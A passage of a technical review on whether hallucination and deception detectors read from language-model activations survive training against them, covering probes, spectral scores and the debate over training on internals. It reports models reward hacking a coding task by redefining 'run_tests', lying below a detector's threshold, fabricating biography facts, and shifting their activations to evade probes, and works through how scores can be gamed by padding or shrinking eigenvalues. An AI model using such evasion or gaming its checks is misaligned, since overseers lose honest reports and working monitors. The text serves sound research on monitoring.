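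The evasive model's lies usually scored below the alarm threshold but still well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also caused more false alarms. So the fixed alarm failed at L1, while much of the ranking survived for a reader at L2.

Two variations gave less encouraging results. A reward model trained on the exact points, as a stand-in for a more capable one, needed a better detector to produce honesty because it learned more easily which lies the detector missed. In another version, a flag lowered the reward immediately, without careful review, so truthful answers could lose points too. Lying then seemed to increase again when the detector caught more than 90 percent of lies, perhaps because the false alarms revealed more about how it worked. That result is preliminary and depends heavily on one model. Cundy and Gleave also tried models with 1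 and 3 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Wong and colleagues applied the monitor to the model during training and included its output directly in the reward. Their coding task has a loophole that a model can find without a hint. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests` will check the answer, and a model that defines its own function with that name replaces the real check. Without a monitor, Qwen3-4B learned to do this in all ten runs. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier setups, including the one in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, needed prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties to get models to cheat.

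To separate a monitor's accuracy from its weaknesses, one experiment used artificial monitors that were given the correct label and flipped it at random. The model can't exploit such errors, because they follow no pattern. Artificial monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy.

The paper's arithmetic explains why the 90-percent monitor worked. Cheating earns 3.5 points but loses 3 when flagged, so at a 90 percent catch rate it averages 0.8. An honest attempt averages about 1.25, given a 35 percent chance of solving the problem and occasional false alarms. With these figures, honesty scores higher on average only if the monitor is right more than about 83 percent of the time. A real monitor needs to be more accurate than that, because the model can search for the monitor's mistakes.

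Answer length was one such weakness. In early experiments, probes that read only the last token or averaged over the whole answer were very sensitive to length, and the model evaded them easily as its answers grew. The averaging probes were probably easy to evade because extra tokens diluted the suspicious ones. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens score 9 each and all others score −1. In an answer of 100 tokens the average is 1, but padding the answer to 300 tokens lowers it to −0.33, below a threshold of zero, although the 20 suspicious tokens haven't changed.

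Probes that score each token separately avoid the averaging, but their scores don't combine well over long answers. Wong and colleagues replaced both kinds of probe with a small neural network that computes features for every token and an attention head that learns how much weight to give each one. This produces one score per answer, and padding should change that score little if the head gives the padding low weight. Cundy and Gleave's detector read only the last token, but they penalised answers longer than 103 tokens, which largely prevented the model from changing the score by padding.

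A more accurate probe improved the model's behaviour more than it improved the probe's reading. The standard probe, trained on general deception data, had an AUROC of 0.84 on the coding task. For comparison, Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs, and it reached 0.983. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as a penalty, the model didn't turn to cheating in any of them, and the probe's reading didn't drift.

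In seven runs with new random seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but it scored the same text 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. The standard probe's score fell by 0.24. A developer who saw only the good behaviour would not have known that the monitor was becoming less effective.

### How hard to push

A monitor that rarely affects the reward changes nothing, and one that dominates it becomes the thing the model learns to satisfy. Wong and colleagues measure this balance over the first 20 steps, before cheating begins:

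$$D \;=\; \text{average of }\; \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}|+|r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

$D$ is the ratio of the monitor's penalty to the rest of the reward. The experiments varied $D$ by changing the size of the penalty, the alarm threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or grew with the score. A larger $D$ was correlated with less cheating (−0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift in the probe's reading (0.24 in absolute value).

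The heaviest setting used a graded penalty of up to twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40 percent of those runs, the model collapsed into giving worthless answers, such as a function that just returns its input. These answers didn't solve the problems, but they avoided the penalty, so they ranked above ordinary failed attempts.

False alarms alone can also change the reading. In one run with a sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, but the monitor initially flagged about 60 percent of its answers. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and its score for the same text had fallen by 0.2. The lower scores made the monitor more accurate on the training answers, because every alarm had been false. But an uncertainty detector with an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 raises many false alarms, so a penalty on its score would pressure the model to lower the reading even on correct answers.

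Under a reward penalty, the drift stayed fairly close to the monitored probe's layer, layer 22 of 36. Probes trained on the same data before the run showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and slightly higher scores in the later layers. By contrast, the attached harmfulness loss described earlier had weakened the original probes from about layer 6 onward. A fixed probe at a distant layer may therefore be a useful second check when the score is used only as a reward, though these results come from one task and one model.

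*Screening* removes flagged answers from the update instead of penalising them. Training then never compares a flagged answer with an unflagged one, so the model gets no direct reward for a lower score. With probes, this eliminated the measured drift. The model could still cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start, because those answers stayed in training and earned full reward.

When screening used perfect labels to remove every successful cheat, four of ten runs still learned to cheat. The labels marked an answer as cheating only if it replaced the test and its solution was wrong, so answers that replaced the test but solved the problem were kept and reinforced the behaviour.

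A model also has less incentive to cheat when it can often earn reward by solving problems honestly. On a set of easier problems, where the model initially solved 49 percent instead of 20 percent, only 60 percent of unmonitored runs cheated.

### A hallucination probe under pressure

Another of these tasks is the most closely related to uncertainty. Qwen3-4B wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people and earned points for correctness, detail and quality. Doubling the weight on detail made it invent facts. Wong and colleagues monitored it with either a probe trained on labelled hallucinations or a separate language model as a judge. They improved their initial versions of both with lower thresholds and easier examples. They also used screening with the probe and a more capable judge. In the table, detail and correctness both range from 0 to 1, and correctness is the share of claims that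 a Wikipedia extract supports.

| Biography model | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Using the judge almost eliminated the fabrication, while using the probe hardly reduced it. The probe had detected 68 percent of bad biographies in the labelled set, but only about 30 percent of those the model produced as it developed the habit of fabricating.

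A sycophancy probe used on a medical task did much better than the hallucination probe, despite a similar AUROC (0.65 against 0.68). The improved version reduced sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. At its lower threshold, it caught 75 percent of sycophantic answers in advance tests and also flagged 48 percent of the others. A probe's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a monitor during training.

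Wong and colleagues don't establish why the hallucination probe's detection rate fell. The trained model may have changed its encoding, or it may have produced a kind of falsehood that the probe had never detected well. With any signal of doubt, training may also have reduced the uncertainty itself. A model rewarded for filling every sentence with exact dates and award years may come to produce them out of habit, without the activations that normally accompany guessing, so a low reading from an uncertainty probe could be accurate.

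### The dispute over training on internals

Researchers disagree about whether to train on such signals at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on what a model produces, never on what a monitoring technique reveals about how it produced it. He says that penalising what the monitor finds teaches the model to hide it, so the developer loses the monitor when it is most needed. His evidence is an OpenAI study of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Light pressure on that reasoning improved the agent without increasing cheating, but with more training the agent kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

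Much of the evidence on probes fits his warning, though the warning was about written reasoning, not activation geometry. Attached losses ruined the original probe within 50 updates, and Wong and colleagues found that a reward penalty was enough to shift its reading, which they say contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas*. But the warning doesn't hold in every case. Cundy and Gleave's models became honest when the detector was accurate, and Prasad and colleagues' probe still worked as a monitor after training.

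Mowshowitz also warns about indirect pressure. If a developer uses a monitor to find and fix faults in a training task, the remaining faults are those the monitor can't detect. OpenAI had found no empirical evidence of this effect, but Cundy and Gleave's results make it more plausible, since their detector only helped label a dataset and the model still learned to evade it under GRPO.

The amount of training pressure on an uncertainty score matters. Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints by the score gives training at most 4 bits of information about it. A monitor that flags or passes 256 answers at each of 400 steps can supply up to 102,400 bits. By this crude count, occasional use of the score is far less dangerous than using it as a reward, but still carries some risk. Taken strictly, Mowshowitz's rule would rule out using an uncertainty score in rewards, data filters or checkpoint selection.

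Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and asks why this should be acceptable for outputs but forbidden for internals. He thinks the answer depends on facts researchers haven't yet established. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so a monitor only has to be harder to evade than the wanted behaviour is to learn.

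A commenter on Nanda's essay objects that the real issue is whether developers still have a detector they haven't trained against. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing left to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may work after another stops working. The commenter also expects companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which would wrongly put the burden of proof on those who doubt the method.

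Nanda worries most about probes that developers retrain during the run. If a model keeps moving away from a fixed probe, developers can still fit a new one afterwards. Constant retraining penalises every encoding a probe can find, so it might eventually leave none. He also expected retraining to make the penalty more effective, as it did in the harmfulness runs of Libon and colleagues. Newly fitted probes still worked after those runs, so the loss he fears hasn't appeared yet, but the runs were short.

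Nanda's position supports uncertainty experiments on research models, with at least one reader that is not used in training. His concern about retraining applies even more to uncertainty, because the labels for each refit may already be out of date.

The AI company Goodfire is the most optimistic of the three, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath argues that methods fail when they work against what the model learns from the data. If training examples require a concept, blocking one direction that encodes it makes the model encode it another way. McGrath proposes working out what the model would learn from each example and choosing which parts to keep. He concedes that naively training through a probe ruins the probe. As a method that held up, he cites the hallucination work of Prasad and colleagues,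 which took its reward from a frozen copy of the model.

That experiment supports him less than he suggests, because the probe that still detected unsupported claims was not the one that supplied the reward. Cundy and Gleave's experiments also show that a model can learn to produce lies that fool a detector running on a frozen copy of the model.

To preserve an independent check, McGrath suggests using tools that need little compute during training and a different set of slower, more thorough tools for testing before release. He calls this hypothetical and accepts that tools which share assumptions may fail together. Wong and colleagues found a similar shared failure among judges. Training against one judge reduced its accuracy by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by between 30 and 34 percent. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* likewise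 reports that deliberate attacks can defeat both activation probes and detectors of out-of-distribution activations.

The unaffected layers in the coding task lend some support to McGrath's argument. But for uncertainty, training on one score and testing with another would give little independent evidence if both summarise the same eigenvalues. A developer who rewards a hidden-state score would do better to reserve a test that compares the model's answers with facts.

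There is also a way to discourage guessing that leaves the signal alone. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a 20 percent chance of guessing right averages 0.2 by guessing. An uncertainty penalty of 0.5 lowers that to −0.3, so admitting ignorance becomes the better choice, but a guess that avoids the penalty still earns 0.2 and beats both. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, a guess with chance $p$ of being right averages

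$$p-(1-p)\,c$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below $c/(1+c)$. With $c=1$, the 20 percent guess averages −0.6 whatever the activations look like, and evading the detector gains nothing. This requires a way to check answers, and a checker with systematic blind spots invites evasion of its own. Where developers have a good one, they can train on it and keep the uncertainty signal for monitoring.

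## Do spectral measures hold up better than linear probes?

Spectral measures resist some changes that break a linear probe, but other changes alter spectral scores without affecting the probe's ranking. The formulas show which changes affect each method. Without a direct test of a spectral score after training against it, the claims below about these scores are derived mathematically and illustrated with invented numbers, except where a named experiment supports them.

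### Rotation, shift and scale

Let $H$ be a matrix with one activation per row and $G = HH^\top$ its Gram matrix. Rotating every activation in the same way multiplies $H$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, and the Gram matrix becomes

$$(HQ)(HQ)^\top \;=\; HQQ^\top H^\top \;=\; HH^\top$$

Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't change any inner product or eigenvalue. The hidden score, matrix entropy and effective rank therefore stay the same, and Raimondi and colleagues prove that the D-Score does too.

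A frozen probe, by contrast, can fail when the activations rotate. Suppose it uses the first coordinate to separate activations at $(1, 0)$ from activations at $(-1, 0)$. A quarter turn moves them to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, where both score zero and the AUROC is 0.5. A half turn swaps the two groups, so the AUROC is 0. A refitted probe would separate them perfectly in both cases.

A model's activations can rotate without any change in its behaviour. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, relies on this. Before each block, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its length (up to a constant). Rotation doesn't affect length, so the weights that read the activation can undo the rotation and the weights that write to it can reapply it. The model then computes the same queries and keys, so its attention maps don't change. LayerNorm,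 an alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the activation's coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others, so an arbitrary rotation no longer leaves the computation unchanged.

EigenScore has the same small flaw. Chen and colleagues' formula subtracts the coordinate mean from each activation, which removes one component out of thousands, and a rotation changes which component that is. The effect should usually be small. For ten answers with activations of length 1, a rotation can change the score by at most 0.92, and the change reaches that limit only if all ten activations are identical and the rotation aligns them exactly with the removed component.

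Real training is unlikely to produce a pure rotation. *ARO* (2026) reports that the computation stays exactly the same only if the embeddings, every layer and the output weights share the same rotation. The layers didn't share one in the harmfulness runs of Fel and colleagues, where the harmfulness direction turned mostly near and above the probe's layer and barely moved below about layer 12. Drift of that kind probably includes stretching as well as rotation, and stretching changes the eigenvalues.

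A shift is the addition of the same vector $b$ to every activation. Like the mean shift described earlier, it leaves a centred covariance matrix unchanged. An uncentred Gram matrix does change:

$$G_{ij} \;\to\; G_{ij} + h_i\cdot b + h_j\cdot b + \lVert b\rVert^2$$

The hidden score, matrix entropy and D-Score all use uncentred matrices in their standard forms, but adding the same vector to every token's activation affects them very differently. If an answer has 100 tokens whose activations are perpendicular to each other and of length 1, adding a vector of length 3 that is perpendicular to all of them leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. One eigenvalue rises from 1 to 901, and the other 99 stay at 1. The hidden score rises only from 0 to 0.07, because it averages the logarithm over all 100 eigenvalues. Matrix entropy falls from 4.61 to 0.78, and the D-Score with a tolerance of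 10 falls from 100 to 1.

A large enough shift would push the D-Score to 1 for every answer, so the score could no longer rank them. A frozen linear probe would still rank them in the same order, because a shift adds the same amount, $w\cdot b$, to all its scores. Centring the activations first removes the problem for spectral measures, and Raimondi and colleagues list this as a possible extension of the D-Score.

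Multiplying every activation by $c$ multiplies the eigenvalues by $c^2$. This adds $2\log c$ to the hidden score but doesn't change matrix entropy, effective rank or the D-Score. Because RMSNorm normalizes the length of activations before each block, a model could give the hidden score nearly any value by scaling its embeddings and the outputs of all its blocks by a common factor, and still produce almost exactly the same text.

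How much this matters depends on the training method. When Fel and colleagues trained Llama with a reward read from a frozen copy, typical activation lengths stayed within 3 percent of their original values, enough to move the hidden score by about 0.06. The attached loss lengthened activations much more, and doubling every token's length would raise the hidden score by 1.39.

Scaling the activations changes EigenScore unevenly across questions because its added constant doesn't scale with them. If activation lengths double, the score rises by 1.39 for ten answers that point in ten different directions, but by only 0.14 for ten identical answers. Longer activations therefore widen the score gap between uncertain and confident questions, and shorter ones narrow it.

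| Change to every activation | Frozen linear probe | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Ranking can fail | Same | Same | Same |
| Shift, uncentred | Same ranking, old threshold may fail | Changes, often little in long answers | Can change a lot | Can change a lot |
| Shift, centred first | Not applicable | Same | Same | Same |
| Scaling by $c$ | Same ranking, old threshold may fail | Rises by $2\log c$ | Same | Same |

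### Where a penalty on the log determinant pushes

These properties concern changes that happen to every activation alike. A penalty on the score itself would push in whichever direction lowers the score fastest. For the hidden score, the gradient with respect to a singular value $\sigma_i$ of the activation matrix is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{HS}}{\partial \sigma_i} \;=\; \frac{2}{m\,\sigma_i}$$

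where $m$ is the number of tokens. The smaller the singular value, the harder the penalty pushes on it. In the earlier worked example, three activations had a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.01, so the singular values were 2, 1 and 0.1. The gradient is 20 times larger along the smallest direction than along the largest.

The table shows each measure's gradient at the original eigenvalues and its score before and after cutting the smallest eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.0001.

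| Measure | Gradient at 2 | Gradient at 1 | Gradient at 0.1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log eigenvalue | 0.33 | 0.67 | 6.67 | −1.07 | −2.61 |
| Effective rank | −0.22 | 0.26 | 1.84 | 2.14 | 1.93 |
| Matrix entropy | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| D-Score, tolerance 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The mean log falls by 1.54, although the cut affected only 0.2 percent of the activations' total squared length. To get the same fall from the largest direction, training would have to shrink its singular value from 2 to 0.2, a change 20 times as large.

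If gradient descent acted directly on the activations, every eigenvalue would fall at the same constant rate, $4/m$. The smallest would reach zero first, long before the largest had changed noticeably. Real training changes the weights, which each affect many activations, so the eigenvalues would change in a less simple way.

The model need not lose any information in the process, as the earlier argument about invertible matrices implies. A later layer could undo the cut by multiplying that direction by ten, so the rest of the network could still use any doubt it carried, even though the hidden score would reflect much less of it.

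The closest experimental precedent involves CKA, which compares two models through the inner products of their activations. It isn't an uncertainty score, but it also depends on Gram matrices. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how researchers altered the activations in several layers to produce CKA values they had chosen in advance, while the models' behaviour hardly changed. For two identical sets of activations, moving one example far enough in one set brought CKA close to zero, though the classes remained just as separable.

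The same loophole works in reverse when training rewards a high score. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) proves that, for a fixed total, a log determinant is highest when the spectrum is even and uses as many directions as possible. The paper uses $\tfrac12\log_2\det(I+A)$, which for a total of 10 equals 1.73 if the total is all in one direction and 5 if it is spread evenly over ten. A model rewarded for a high log determinant could gain a lot by adding slight variation in unused directions, even if that variation meant nothing. In the three-activation example, raising the smallest eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.77 to the mean log, though that direction would still hold less than 2 percent of the total.

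### Floors and counts

Adding a constant to the eigenvalues limits what a penalty can gain from the smallest ones. With EigenScore's constant $\alpha$ and $K$ answers, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \sigma_i} \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_i}{\sigma_i^2+\alpha}$$

It peaks where $\sigma_i=\sqrt{\alpha}$, about 0.03 for the usual constant of 0.001, and falls towards zero as $\sigma_i$ shrinks further. Shrinking a direction far below that point therefore barely lowers the score. In the altered example, the score falls from −1.04 to −1.81, half as far as without the constant. With a constant of 0.1, it would fall only from −0.23 to −0.27, but the measure would also miss genuine disagreement that shows up as small differences between activations.

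The floor doesn't scale with the activations, so shrinking them is another way to defeat the score. If all the activations become a hundred times shorter, even perpendicular answers fall below the floor. Ten perpendicular activations of length 1 have an EigenScore of about 0, and ten identical ones have −5.99. At a hundredth of that length, they would score −6.81 and −6.84. The ranking would be the same, but a little noise would hide the difference. Dividing the activations by their typical length before computing the score would prevent this.

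Matrix entropy already includes that kind of normalisation, and its gradient is strongest along the middle direction in the example, so a penalty would push less on directions that hardly matter. Matrix entropy can still be lowered without removing any spread. Doubling the largest singular value from 2 to 4 reduces it from 0.51 to 0.23 and leaves the other two directions unchanged. This takes a much bigger change to the activations than the trick that works on the mean log. RMSNorm would also shrink the other directions relative to the inflated one, so later layers would have to compensate. A penalty on matrix entropy may therefore be harder to get around without affecting behaviour, though this is a guess about how training would go.

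The D-Score gives almost no gradient because it is a count. It stays constant until a singular value crosses the cut-off, then jumps by one. Using it as an attached loss would train nothing. A developer could replace the count with a smooth approximation, which would bring back a gradient along directions near the cut-off. Another option is to penalise the *stable rank*, the total of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. Raimondi and colleagues prove that

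$$D_\tau \;\le\; \tau^2\cdot\text{stable rank}$$

but this is a weak constraint. The stable rank is never below 1, so with a tolerance of 10 the limit is never below 100, more than the number of tokens in many answers.

When the D-Score is a detached reward, a model can still be trained against it without a gradient, because reinforcement learning requires only a number for each answer. If four answers have counts of 12, 12, 13 and 15, GRPO can favour the answers with lower counts and teach the model to write whatever text produces low counts, which might just be shorter text.

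### Where a constrained concept goes

All this assumes that uncertainty stays where the score can detect it. Fel and colleagues analysed what happens to a concept when training blocks the direction that encodes it, which is roughly what a very strong penalty does. Their theory covers linear directions, not spectral scores, but it helps predict what a monitor would need to measure.

In their simplest model, an encoder $W$ turns an input into an activation, a fixed projection $P$ removes the direction that encodes an unwanted feature $u$, and output weights $w$ make the prediction. Let $W_u$ be the column of the encoder that writes $u$, and $\delta$ the prediction error. Under gradient descent, the column changes at the rate

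$$\dot W_u \;=\; -(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\,u]$$

$P$ blocks the gradient to the old encoding. But after the projection, the model makes errors that $u$ would have helped it avoid, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$ isn't zero. With squared loss, it equals $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight that the best linear predictor would give to $u$. A new encoding therefore starts to grow immediately along $Pw$, a direction that the output weights already use. A probe frozen on the old direction no longer detects the concept, even though a refitted linear probe does.

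Whether uncertainty would return this way depends on $\beta$, that is, on whether uncertainty helps with the task. It probably helps when a model learns to predict text, since the model's output probabilities should be more spread out where it knows less. If a reward scheme always scores guessing higher than admitting ignorance, uncertainty may be of little use for the task, and this argument gives no reason to expect a lost signal to return. Both conclusions are inferences from a small linear model.

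A model can encode a concept nonlinearly when the projection that removes it is recomputed often during training. Fel and colleagues trained a small network with one nonlinear block below the projection and one above it, and recomputed the projection at regular intervals, with a single run for each interval. When they recomputed it every 20 steps or more, the concept had time to return in linear form, and a linear probe explained 90 to 93 percent of its variance. When they recomputed it every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4 percent, but a small neural network explained 99 percent. The trained model was still using the concept, since its accuracy right after a fresh projection was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806 and well above the 0.652 achievable without the concept.

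The critical interval depends on how long training runs. In a similar experiment with five seeds, refitting every 20 steps first produced linear encodings, but the model switched to the nonlinear one after several hundred steps. Fel and colleagues attribute the delay to two changes that have to happen together. The lower block has to write the new code and the upper block has to learn to read it, and neither change helps much alone. A short experiment could therefore end before the nonlinear code appears.

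The code is approximately a product of the concept $u$ and another feature $c$ that the model needs. Suppose $c$ is 1 or −1 equally often, and the activation has two coordinates, $c$ and $uc$. When $u=1$, the activations are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. When $u=-1$, they are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups average $(0,0)$, so no linear probe can separate them. Multiplying the two coordinates gives $u$. A nonlinear layer can approximate this product, which is how the next block recovers the concept.

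Fel and colleagues found a nonlinear code for the concept even in untrained networks. With the linear direction removed, a small neural network could still explain about 95 percent of the concept's variance. A nonlinear probe's success therefore doesn't prove that training moved the concept into such a code, although repeated refitting did strengthen the code and train the upper block to use it.

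They found a similar pattern in DINOv2, a large image model. They trained it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training set they made, every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water, so a model could classify the birds from the background alone. During training, they applied LEACE at layer 9. This method removes linearly readable information by making the groups' average activations equal.

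At that layer, the original linear probe for the background fell to an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, both linear probes worked again, so the later layers had made the background linearly decodable again. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer instead, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes didn't appear.

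The Waterbirds result shows that a widely used kind of network can still encode a concept in its covariances when its averages no longer differ. It doesn't establish that the code is a product, as it is in the small network. The result concerns image backgrounds and a method that erases linear information outright. The harmfulness experiments with language models showed little sign of such a code.

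### Would a covariance-based score detect the code?

It seems natural to expect a measure based on covariance to find information stored in covariance. In the example with coordinates $c$ and $uc$, it wouldn't. The two groups have the covariance matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and both have eigenvalues 2 and 0. The points lie along one diagonal when $u=1$ and along the other when $u=-1$. Only the orientation differs, so every spectral score is the same for both groups.

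The drawback of rotation invariance is that the score can't distinguish two groups of activations that are rotated copies of each other. Refitting wouldn't help, because the groups have the same eigenvalues, so no threshold, sign or function of the eigenvalues can separate them. The score would also have to use the eigenvectors, which record orientation, and it could then become outdated when the activations rotate. The other option is to read a later layer that has already decoded the concept.

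A spectral score can detect the code if uncertainty changes the amount of variation. Suppose the second coordinate is always 0 when the model is sure, and is 1 or −1 independently of $c$ when it is unsure. The covariance eigenvalues are then 1 and 0 for the sure cases and 1 and 1 for the unsure ones. Matrix entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, which corresponds to an increase from one effective direction to two.

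So the outcome depends on whether a model encodes doubt as a sign or as an amount, and nobody has established which is more common. Fel and colleagues describe the covariances of the Waterbirds groups as differing in orientation, which is the less favourable case for a spectral score. But a sign suits the Waterbirds backgrounds because each is either land or water. Uncertainty comes in degrees, so doubt may be more likely to change the amount of variation, as the hypothesis behind these measures assumes.

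Spectral measures also depend on what each row of the matrix represents. The covariances in these experiments are computed across many inputs, whereas Yeats and colleagues compute the hidden score and matrix entropy across the tokens of one answer. If a model is equally unsure throughout an answer, $u$ stays constant while $c$ varies from token to token, and the example still applies. If doubt affects only one token, such as a date, a code in that token would contribute little to the answer's spectrum, whatever its form.

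### Which measure should resist which pressure?

Judging by their formulas, matrix entropy and the D-Score should hold up better under ordinary training if they are computed on centred activations, because rotating, shifting or rescaling all the activations together leaves them unchanged. The hidden score would need at least a new threshold when activation lengths change. But matrix entropy and the D-Score can still change if training stretches or compresses some directions more than others, as it must have in the post-trained Qwen models described earlier, because their effective rank was lower.

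When training penalises a linear probe, spectral measures should change less than the probe does. Completely removing one direction leaves each eigenvalue between its old value and the next one down. If the largest singular value stays the same, this removal can lower the D-Score by at most one. Matrix entropy also changes little if the removed direction holds only a few percent of the total. But in practice, training against a probe altered several layers and lengthened activations, so the effect on spectral measures could be much larger. A developer could measure this effect by computing the scores on models already trained this way.

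A penalty on a spectral score itself is the case where the choice of formula matters most.

| Pressure | Should hold up best | Most at risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Centred matrix entropy, centred D-Score | The hidden score's old threshold | Partly tested, with effective rank |
| Detached reward | None has an advantage from its formula | Any score that varies with length or style | Untested for detection |
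| Attached loss on a linear probe | Matrix entropy, D-Score | The penalised probe | Tested only for probes |
| Attached loss on the hidden score | D-Score, matrix entropy | Hidden score | Untested |
| Attached loss on matrix entropy | Possibly the hidden score | Matrix entropy, D-Score | Untested |

The last row reverses the order because inflating one direction lowers both matrix entropy and the D-Score but raises the hidden score. With a detached reward, the model changes what it writes, and none of the invariances apply to changes in the text.

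Even a perfectly stable EigenScore could be less useful than a frozen probe whose signal has drifted a good deal, because EigenScore is weaker to begin with. In the OpenHalDet comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.620 and the SAPLMA probe 0.810. Under the rough formula used earlier for rotated directions, the signal would have to rotate about 70 degrees away from a linear probe that starts at 0.810 before the probe did as badly as EigenScore. This comparison doesn't cover a penalty aimed at the probe itself.

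Computing the mean log and matrix entropy together could expose the easiest form of circumvention. In the altered example, the mean log fell from −1.07 to −2.61, while matrix entropy only fell from 0.51 to 0.50. If the middle eigenvalue had shrunk from 1 to 0.1 instead, the mean log would have fallen to −1.84 and matrix entropy to 0.13. A large fall in the mean log with little change in matrix entropy would therefore suggest that training had shrunk eigenvalues that were already small. A fall in both would still not prove that the model had become more certain.

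## How can one test whether a signal has survived?

Training changes both what a model writes and how it encodes a given text, and either can change an uncertainty score. A test has to measure these two effects separately, then compare the score with what the model knows. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from linear probes that detect harmful requests, so we can only infer that it applies to uncertainty, and to spectral scores in particular.

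### Before training starts

The tester first writes down the full method for reading the signal. For a probe, that means its weights, layer, token positions and threshold. A spectral score also needs its formula, sign and any centring, and EigenScore needs the number of samples and the temperature. The tester should make these choices using different questions from those in the final test.

Setting the threshold takes plenty of data. With 1,000 correct answers and a target of 1 percent false alarms, only about ten answers determine where the threshold falls. By chance alone, another 1,000 correct answers could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16 false alarms.

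Deciding in advance what counts as failure also helps. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counted a frozen safety probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70, and tested only probes that started at 0.75 or more. EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.620 on Llama-3.1-8B in the OpenHalDet comparison, so it would have been excluded even before training. Testing a signal that weak requires a smaller failure margin, and therefore more questions.

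### The same text through both models

The tester saves answers from the original model and runs them through both the original and the trained model. Because the text is identical, any difference in score comes from how the models encode it. For EigenScore or effective rank, the tester reuses the same ten saved answers to each question.

Let $S_M(y)$ be the average score that model $M$ gives to a set of texts $y$. The total change then splits into two parts:

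$$S_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}})-S_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{old}})-S_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{old}})}_{\text{encoding}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}})-S_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{old}})}_{\text{wording}}$$

In the example at the start, the average number of effective directions fell from 12 to 8. If the new model averages 11 on the old answers, one of the four lost directions is due to changed encoding and the other three are due to changed answers.

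The text's format also has to stay fixed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes in random networks were right 21 to 29 percent of the time on new numbered text, but only 11 to 12 percent of the time without the numbering.

A survival result also means little if training barely changed the model. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, activations from the available reinforcement-learning checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals. The study left those checkpoints out because testing a probe on them couldn't show whether it survives change.

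### A threshold can fail while the ranking survives

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, averaging 0 for negative cases and 3 for positive cases. A threshold of 2.33 falsely flags 1 percent of the negatives and catches 75 percent of the positives. The table shows what happens if training shifts the scores and the threshold stays the same.

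| Change | AUROC | False alarms | Positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Both averages fall by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Both averages rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| All scores multiplied by 1.5 | 0.98 | 6% | 93% |
| Only the positive average falls, to 1 | 0.76 | 1% | 9% |

The first three changes don't affect AUROC because they preserve the order of the scores. Only the last change brings the two groups closer together.

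Real updates produce similar failures. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later release and kept the probe and threshold. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, yet the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. None of these probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

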